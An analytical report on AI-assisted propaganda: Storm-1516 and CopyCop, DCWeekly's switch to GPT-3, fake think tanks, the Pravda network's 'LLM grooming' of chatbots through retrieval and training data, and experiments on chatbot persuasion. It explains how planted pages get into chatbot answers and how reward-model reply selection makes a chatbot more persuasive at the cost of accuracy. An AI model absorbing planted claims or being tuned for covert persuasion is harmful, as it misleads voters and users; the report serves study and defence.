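Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network. VIGINUM separates them, which fits the evidence better. Other Russian operators also publish on CopyCop's sites, and Storm-1516 can launch a story without them. VIGINUM analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, 35 of them aimed at Ukraine. They generally followed the same steps, though some skipped the second:

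1. Somebody posts the story for the first time. In 45 operations this was a throwaway account, often posing as a whistleblower, and in at least 18 it was a CopyCop site or account. Others began with influencers or news outlets that VIGINUM believes the operators paid.
2. A foreign outlet launders the story by running it as news. This happened in at least half of the operations, mostly through outlets in Africa and the Middle East. One of them, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for an article.
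3. Pro-Russian influencers and paid accounts amplify the story, and CopyCop's sites reprint it, sometimes on more than 100 sites at once. One X user admitted taking $100 to post a video.
4. People outside the operation pick it up, including foreign sympathisers and occasionally politicians.

The operators put some effort into the throwaway accounts. In November 2023 they used an invented freelance journalist, Jules Vincent, whose X account posted about the environment for 12 days. A YouTube account in the same name then released a video claiming that President Volodymyr Zelensky and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine.

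A story from the same month spread much more widely. It claimed that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. At the time, Storm-1516 usually started its stories with a throwaway account, and DCWeekly helped to pass this one off as American news. Brokers involved in the yacht sales denied the claim, but tens of thousands of social media users still repeated it, according to *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). JD Vance, then a senator and now vice-president, cited it when he explained why he opposed further support for Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House of Representatives, also shared it.

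That puts the yacht story in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, whereas Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Three or Four. Vance used the story to defend his position on aid, but there is no evidence that he held that position because of it.

In December 2023, Storm-1516 claimed that Ukraine had murdered an Egyptian journalist. Clemson's researchers found that, in the first 48 hours, the claim appeared in 35% of X posts that included the word "Zelensky". That figure would include posts that debunked or mocked the story.

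### DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI

DCWeekly is a rare case where researchers could observe a propaganda site before and after it began using a language model. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT, often replacing the outlet's name with DCWeekly's. After that date, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is fairly certain because the wording stopped matching other websites, and one article from that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

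Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a slump in the two months leading up to the switch. The researchers left the slump out of the baseline because it would have exaggerated the increase.

The operators had previously copied and pasted articles, so easier writing does not obviously explain the increase. AI may have helped more with other steps. Leaked text shows that the operators used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish. A model could also translate Russian reports and slant neutral ones, which gave the site more material.

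To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts text into 28 topics and estimates what share of an article, *p*ᵢ, belongs to each. They then calculated each article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

An article on a single topic scores 0. One divided equally between two topics scores 0.69 if the logarithms are natural, and the score rises with more topics. After the switch, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%.

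The higher score means that a typical article mixed more topics, which is only indirect evidence that the site covered more subjects. If DCWeekly had published 28 articles, each on a different topic, its average score would have been 0 despite the broad coverage. The wider set of outlets that the operators drew on is better evidence.

The emphasis also shifted towards guns and crime. The researchers had another model score articles from June and October from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned certain subjects. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. This control matters because Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and war coverage could have raised the scores.

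For the survey, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and settled on the main claim of each. American adults then read an article and said how far they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website. The analysis covers 880 people.

Both sets of articles substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. GPT-3 therefore made the text original without an obvious loss of persuasiveness, though a small one could have gone undetected.

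The survey compared GPT-3's rewrites with DCWeekly's older articles, which came from other outlets, so it does not show how the model compares with a propagandist writing from scratch. Participants also read articles supplied in the survey, whereas DCWeekly had to attract its readers.

A more basic weakness is that the before-and-after design cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other changes around the same time. The operators changed their sources when they adopted AI, and the researchers acknowledge that the operators may also have gained staff or money then. The war in Gaza began 17 days later. Comparison with a similar site that kept copying articles throughout would have helped, but the study didn't include one.

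### Which model wrote the articles?

In 2023, articles on DCWeekly identified the model as GPT-3. CopyCop later moved to models on its own servers, where no AI company can monitor it, so the model became harder to identify. Recorded Future suggests it is Meta's Llama 3. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. During a later interview with him on French television, a screen showed code for running a model locally. One article also contained model-generated text giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff listed for one version of Llama 3.

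This is good evidence for the Llama family but weaker for a particular version. Recorded Future named its two likely candidates because they were the most popular uncensored versions on sites where people download models. The company also suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which may be why so many stray comments appeared on CopyCop's pages.

Icard and colleagues looked for evidence in the text of 2,646 French articles published on CopyCop sites between December 2024 and December 2025. For comparison, they selected 2,385 articles by human journalists on similar subjects from the same period, supplied by the publisher Ouest-France.

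| Measure | CopyCop articles | Human-written press |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences containing a quotation | 11% | 32% |
| Objectivity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Articles that share more than half their sentences with another article | 10% | 2.5% |

The objectivity score compares factual markers, such as names, dates and amounts, with markers of opinion. CopyCop scored lower on 19 of 20 topics. Its articles were also vaguer and more negative, and by one measure they became more negative towards the end. These traits don't prove that AI wrote the articles, because a human propagandist could also write vaguely and without quoting anyone.

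Leaked instructions are much stronger evidence. The researchers used a language model to search for them and found traces on 50 of the 84 sites, in 238 articles (9% of the total). Some were English phrases in French text, and others were comments on the task by the model that wrote the article. One article opened with ten editorial instructions, including to condemn Macron and Zelensky, write positively about Vladimir Putin and not mention other media. That last instruction could explain why CopyCop's articles quote so little. The counts are approximate because nobody checked the search model's detections against human labels.

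To identify the model, Icard and colleagues used a rewriting test called RAIDAR. It assumes that a model will make fewer changes to AI-written text than to human writing, because the AI text is already closer to what the model would produce. Seven models rewrote every article from both collections seven times. The researchers then measured how similar each rewrite was to its original:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

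For example, if turning an original into a longer, 1,500-character rewrite takes 300 edits, the similarity is 0.8. If Llama 3 wrote CopyCop's articles, Llama 3 models should change them less than they change the human-written ones.

All three Llama 3 models in the test changed CopyCop's articles less than the human-written ones, but so did a model from the French company Mistral and another model based on it. The difference was largest for Mistral's own model. Google's Gemma changed CopyCop's articles more than the human-written ones, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

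The test is therefore consistent with Llama 3 but does not single it out. CopyCop may have used both Llama and Mistral models, or the two families may respond to text in similar ways. The effects were small, and none of the seven models tested was from OpenAI. The two collections also differ in style and purpose, which could affect how heavily a model edits them. The study did not include French articles known to come from Llama 3, which would have shown what result to expect. Llama 3 remains the most likely source, mainly because of Dougan's statements and the technical traces.

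### The 2026 midterms

Storm-1516 became more active in 2026. Bloomberg identified more than 190 of its fabricated stories between August 2023 and April 2026, according to Meduza, and the network was producing them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for the network in the first quarter, though one story can have many videos.

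Most of the stories' audience was on X. One account, Johnny Midnight, had posted almost 60 of the stories to more than 630,000 followers. X banned it after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment. Such an account already has followers, and a fake newspaper can give it something to link to.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Some chatbots repeated the claim. Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. The Walz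 video had more than five million views on X in under 24 hours, according to VIGINUM.

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, reports that the account behind the Talarico video used a real man's name and photo. Shalev writes that 15 bots shared the video at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) also describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

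Russian operators were using bots that autumn to inflate the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The Talarico video's 850,000 views could therefore have come from far fewer people, some of whom may not have believed it or may have lived outside Texas.

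The famous people who appear to repeat a claim can also be fake. In clips that began appearing in September, AI-generated versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacked Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes warned people about the Russian campaign. The yacht story remains a much clearer example of politicians spreading a fabrication as if it were true.

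There is no published evidence that any of these stories changed votes. Election results alone cannot show whether they did, because many other things affect how people vote. Researchers would need to compare the votes of people who saw a story with those of similar people who did not. Storm-1516 produced several dozen stories about Hungary, but if they were meant to help Viktor Orbán, the EU leader friendliest to Moscow, they did not stop him from losing the election that April.

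Fake local news sites also promoted Democrats in important House races during the midterm campaign, according to *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). Nobody has established who runs them.

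## Fake think tanks and websites that chatbots cite

A fake local newspaper has little authority beyond the town it claims to cover, so some operators instead set up a research institute or place articles in publications that already have readers. In 2026 OpenAI exposed three such operations, two run from Russia and one from Iran. Each used ChatGPT for only a small part of its work.

### The International Burke Institute

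The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the ChatGPT accounts promoting it very likely came from Russia. The users wrote their requests in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told the model to hide any sign of their native language. They posted the results on five platforms, sometimes under the institute's name and sometimes from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except share its articles.

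The institute's website promoted a "sovereignty index" of countries that made Russia look good. One report gave the United States the highest score in the world, but used it to argue that President Trump had given away some of that sovereignty on a visit to Beijing. An index is useful to propagandists because journalists can quote a ranking without repeating the argument behind it.

The operators published the index alongside other people's scholarship. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photo of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence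 operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

None of the articles came from OpenAI's models. Copying an article is as easy as generating one, and a real scholar's work holds up better under close reading. But anyone who searches for a sentence from the copy may find the original, which is how CounterPunch's editors caught Alice Donovan.

A fake institute that uses a respected person's name can be more persuasive than another thousand posts from unknown accounts, because the name gives readers a new reason to believe a claim and the extra posts don't. Few readers will ask whether the person agreed to its use. Anyone who cites the institute in good faith also passes its claims to people who would never have seen its posts.

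That argument is about what the institute could have become, since most of its posts drew few views. The operators' Telegram channels, some of which shared its material, generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale and reported no case of a journalist or official relying on the index.

A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. OpenAI could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. The people in Israel may have known about the Russian operators, or thought they were working for a genuine institute.

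### Unwitting researchers and invented journalists

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations. The Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a Social Research Center that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled the centre through an invented woman, Mia Clark. Its researchers were real people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the centre published was their original research. OpenAI found signs linking the operation to Politology, the organisation behind the Russian operator at Radio Lengo Songo.

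Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to create fake leaked documents and script audio recordings. They mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. By their own account, in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

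OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, but also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Such claims have misled investigators before. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that an earlier Category Three rating had rested on a Russian operation's media partnerships, which were probably fictional. The Lima story at least has press coverage that outsiders can check.

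The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and pitched their articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names, in about a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that pieces by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper, Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos. The Daily Kos placement was less valuable because no editor had vouched for the material. Daily Kos told NPR that a persona had posted in its community section, where staff do not review posts before publication.

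A hundred articles in 15 months is about one a month for each invented journalist, roughly the same rate as Alice Donovan's submissions to CounterPunch. One writer could have written them all, so the operators probably gained little from writing faster. They used ChatGPT to improve the English of long articles and to draft the pitches. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian articles seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Nobody outside the operation knows how many pitches editors refused.

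The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few views, likes or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category Two and the articles Category Four. Since the operators and the AI tool were the same, the difference probably came from the outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, though it is unknown how many of them saw an Iranian article. OpenAI has also found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The operators who manage this may also be more skilled in other ways. The Iranian activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company.

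### Retrieval and training

Fake think tanks and websites can now reach people through chatbots, as well as through editors who mistake them for real sources. A chatbot may retrieve their pages while answering a question, or a developer may have used the pages to train the model.

In retrieval, the chatbot's software turns a user's question into a web search, fetches some of the results and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from them. A page can therefore reach people without any human visitors, as long as it comes up in the search. If 5,000 people ask about an obscure border incident and the chatbot uses the same page each time, all 5,000 read a version of its contents, even if none of them visits it. A chatbot can start using a page within hours of publication, and can stop as soon as the page goes offline or a better source outranks it. The answer often includes a link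 that investigators can follow.

Getting a claim into a model through training takes much longer. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, and the model learns by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adjusting its parameters. One page among billions has almost no effect, so a propagandist would need many pages that repeat the claim and get through the developer's filters. If that works, the model may produce the claim without searching, with no link to its origin, and taking the pages down does not change the model.

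"LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) means planting false claims online in the hope of influencing chatbots, either through their training data or through the web pages they retrieve when answering. The term covers both routes, but a chatbot citing a propaganda site is evidence only that it retrieved the page, not that the site influenced its training.

### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audits

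The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of LLM grooming. Its sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish no original reporting, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains. Quelle and colleagues put its 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles on some 150 sites. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles in 2025, or about 17,000 a day, and the network now has nearly 300 active sites. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

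In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Its huge output and tiny audience fit that explanation, but they would also make sense if a contractor ran the network and was paid by the article.

NewsGuard tests chatbots by asking about each false claim in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true, a "leading" prompt assumes that it is, and a "malign" prompt asks for help in spreading it. In March 2025 the company tested ten chatbots on 15 claims from the Pravda network, which gives 450 answers at three prompts per claim. According to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%.

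In late April 2026, NewsGuard put 60 prompts to the free version of Claude, covering ten pro-Kremlin and ten pro-Iranian claims. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, reported how often it repeated them:

| Claims | Innocent and leading prompts | Malign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Kremlin | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Pro-Iranian | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 of 10 |

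One of the pro-Kremlin claims was that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Another Russian operation had invented the figure, and 11 Pravda sites had spread it. Claude repeated the claim in answer to a leading prompt and cited a Pravda site. It also cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT that gave a total of 45 deaths, which was accurate at the time.

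NewsGuard called the 15% a sharp increase, because in seven earlier audits Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers to similar prompts. But 15% is three answers out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If the rate were still 4%, about one test in 23 of this size would produce three or more such answers by chance. The rate probably did increase, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. NewsGuard had also ranked Claude first of ten chatbots in all seven earlier audits, so this result is weak evidence about the other nine.

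Publicity may be one reason chatbots cite the Pravda network. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the network could push its sites up the search results. A journalist who links to a site to warn readers about it may therefore help a chatbot find it.

### Grooming or gaps in the sources?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's interpretation. They objected that its March 2025 report did not publish the full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They suggested the cause might be data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject uses whatever it finds.

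In April 2025 the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Three prompts were about well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had debunked. Five came from NewsGuard, and five copied very specific claims from Pravda sites, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia.

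Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from Copilot. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 citations were in answers to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 were in answers to the very specific ones, and none were in answers about the well-known falsehoods. Most of the 34 answers did not endorse the claim, but about ten presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

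The gap between NewsGuard's 34% and this 5% is smaller than it looks. In a third of its prompts, NewsGuard asked chatbots to help spread a claim, which tests whether they will assist a propagandist rather than whether they mislead an ordinary user. The two tests also used different chatbots and scoring methods.

The two explanations are also compatible. Someone who invents an event creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has covered it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids can be artificial, and NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi wrote about propagandists exploiting such gaps in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The two explanations differ on whether flooding the web helps. If gaps matter more than volume, most of Pravda's millions of articles are wasted, and an operator with a single page on a neglected subject could do just as well.

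The experiment provides less evidence about training. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so with a Pravda link. The others could have drawn on different web pages or on something the model learned in training, and the experiment can't show which.

NPR ran a more recent test using fact-checking material from NewsGuard. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, every chatbot rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

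### State media in training data

The best evidence on how training text affects models concerns state media, not networks of planted sites. Waight and co-authors found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that models rate governments more favourably when users ask in the national language of a country with tighter media control. Quelle and colleagues cite this as showing that state control of the media shapes models through their training text.

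A government that controls most of a country's press can influence a large share of the text in that country's language. The Pravda network's main language is English, which has far more text. If a developer collected all 6.3 million of the network's 2025 articles in a dataset of three billion pages, they would make up about 0.2% of it. Since the articles are copies, duplicate filters could remove many of them. The *Nature* finding shows that state-controlled text can tilt a model's answers, but not that Pravda's text has done so.

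### The Hanover Institute for Public Policy

A government can also write for chatbots fairly openly. The American firm Piro created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the Israeli government and has received $900,000 for its work, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). The institute began publishing on 6 August 2026 and put out more than 100 reports in its first week and a half.

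Many of the titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?" The reports have footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone, but no named authors. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through the AI detector GPTZero, which classed all of them as AI-written, 11 with high confidence. Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the work for Israel was meant to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record.

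Unlike the Burke Institute, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy discloses its sponsor, Israel's government advertising agency, in a small notice at the bottom of its site. Its report *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is also on file with the US Justice Department under the law on foreign agents. A careful visitor can therefore find out who paid. But a chatbot may quote a statistic from a report and leave out the notice, so the user doesn't learn that a government sponsored the think tank.

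Responsible Statecraft did not show that any chatbot had cited Hanover. If chatbots cite such sites mostly because of data voids, they are less likely to cite Hanover on broad questions about Gaza, which thousands of other pages answer, than on narrower questions, where a Hanover report may match the user's wording almost exactly.

There is some evidence for an older Israeli project, in which Brad Parscale, once Trump's campaign manager, created pro-Israel websites meant to influence chatbots as part of a $46.5 million contract. Responsible Statecraft reports that a Drop Site investigation found that several chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had been "successfully trained" on data from these sites. It adds that other chatbots often cited the sites without mentioning Israel's role. Those citations show that the sites reached users through retrieval. Testing for an effect of training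 would require switching off web search and seeing whether the same material still appeared.

### The Talarico video

The morning after Storm-1516's false video about the Senate candidate James Talarico appeared on X, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

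No developer trains and releases a model that quickly, so the claim must have come from material the systems found online. The pages cited in the AI Overview did not mention the accusation, so they could not be used to identify that material. A reader who did not open the links would have thought the answer was well sourced.

The timing fits the data-void explanation. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real man whose name the video used had denied being in it, but this report appeared only on 21 October, the day of NewsGuard's test. In contrast, news organisations had had weeks to cover the monastery, and the AI Overview handled NPR's question about it correctly.

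It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots. The video also spread on X, and the AI answers may have been an unplanned benefit. There is no public figure for how many people received or believed those answers. Google and Microsoft could count the recipients, but they did not respond to NewsGuard.

In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations wants chatbots to warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass their data-void warnings to the chatbots that use those engines. Such a warning would have been appropriate for the Talarico question, but the software would first have had to detect that its citations did not support its answer.

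## Survey experiments on persuasion by chatbot

An operator can run its own chatbot and instruct it to argue for one side of a political question, instead of hoping that chatbots from Google, Microsoft and other companies will pick up a false claim. The 2023 forecast expected this one-to-one tactic to be new, and researchers have since tested it in experiments with more than 100,000 participants.

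### How the experiments work

Most of these studies follow the same steps. Participants, usually paid volunteers from an online survey panel, rate how far they agree with a political statement. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. The treatment group chats with a model that has instructions to argue for one side, while the control group typically chats with a model about something other than politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

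effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

If the treatment group ends at 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. That difference could come from everyone moving 9 points or a tenth of people moving 90, so it does not mean that 9% of people switched sides. Other studies measure the share of people who support a policy, where an effect of 9 points means nine more supporters in every hundred people. Researchers call both percentage points, but they are not directly comparable.

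Because participants are randomly assigned to groups, these experiments give good evidence that the conversation changed people's answers. They can also show which models or instructions work best, but not how many people would have such a conversation without being paid. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one in fifty of those an operator contacts will hold one, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.2 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) aims to overcome this limit with a field experiment, described in the next section. A later section looks at how many voters reply to a bot in practice.

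### The Levers study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments that tested how persuasive 19 language models were in conversations about 707 political issues. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

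Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. Conversation was therefore roughly one and a half times as persuasive, but it took several times as long as reading a message, which takes about a minute. An operator who can't get people to talk for nine minutes may do better with the message.

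A month later, the researchers again surveyed the views of some participants who had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The study's title refers to the things an operator could change to make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Effect added, in points on a 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 |
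| Picking replies with a persuasion-scoring model, for open-weight Llama models | 2.32 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Larger models were generally more persuasive, but this pattern was not reliable among models that companies had trained further in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok 3 (9.05), which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.50 points. That is more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation, so the later stages of training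 may matter more than size.

The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made little difference. Using a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change somebody's mind, worked better. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

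Generating 12 drafts of 300 tokens for each of seven replies would cost only about 25 cents at $10 per million tokens. Training the reward model is harder. The researchers used 56,283 conversations for which they had measured the change in opinion, and an operator on social media seldom has such measurements.

Of eight sets of instructions to the model, the most persuasive was to present facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts with listening to the person at length. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

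### Persuasion and accuracy

Many of those claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 of them from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

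The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5. The 500 conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims each, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate.

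False claims may persuade people better than true ones, or a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make up information. The model was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instructions to use facts. This supports the second explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

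### Candidates in real elections

People may be harder to persuade about a candidate they already know than about a policy they have hardly thought about. In *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Rand and co-authors reported experiments that tested this on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two.

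A chatbot that supported a participant's preferred candidate strengthened that preference slightly. One that supported the other candidate had a larger effect, perhaps partly because someone already almost certain to vote for Harris has little room to become more certain. The results were similar in Canada, where the chatbots supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

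The researchers told the chatbots to be polite and factual. Evidence about policy was more persuasive than talk about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. All participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which an influence operation would conceal. They also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers did not check how they voted.

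### Comparison with adverts and people

A chatbot gives a campaign an advantage only if it works better than what the campaign already does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven different models, four in each experiment.

In August 2025, conversations with chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots that argued against a minimum wage increase moved opinion towards their position by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the video blank, and the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier study.

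The videos were also much shorter than the conversations, in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. A fairer test for a campaign with a fixed budget would compare one conversation with as many adverts as the same money would buy. Adverts also reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

The November 2025 experiment compared newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, relative to the control group. The margins of error on these overall figures are wide, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues.

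The instructions that worked best in the *Levers* study did not work for every model. Telling Claude to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but the same instructions cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 was most persuasive when it could choose its own approach, which often included urging people to take concrete action. An operator who switches models would therefore have to test the instructions again.

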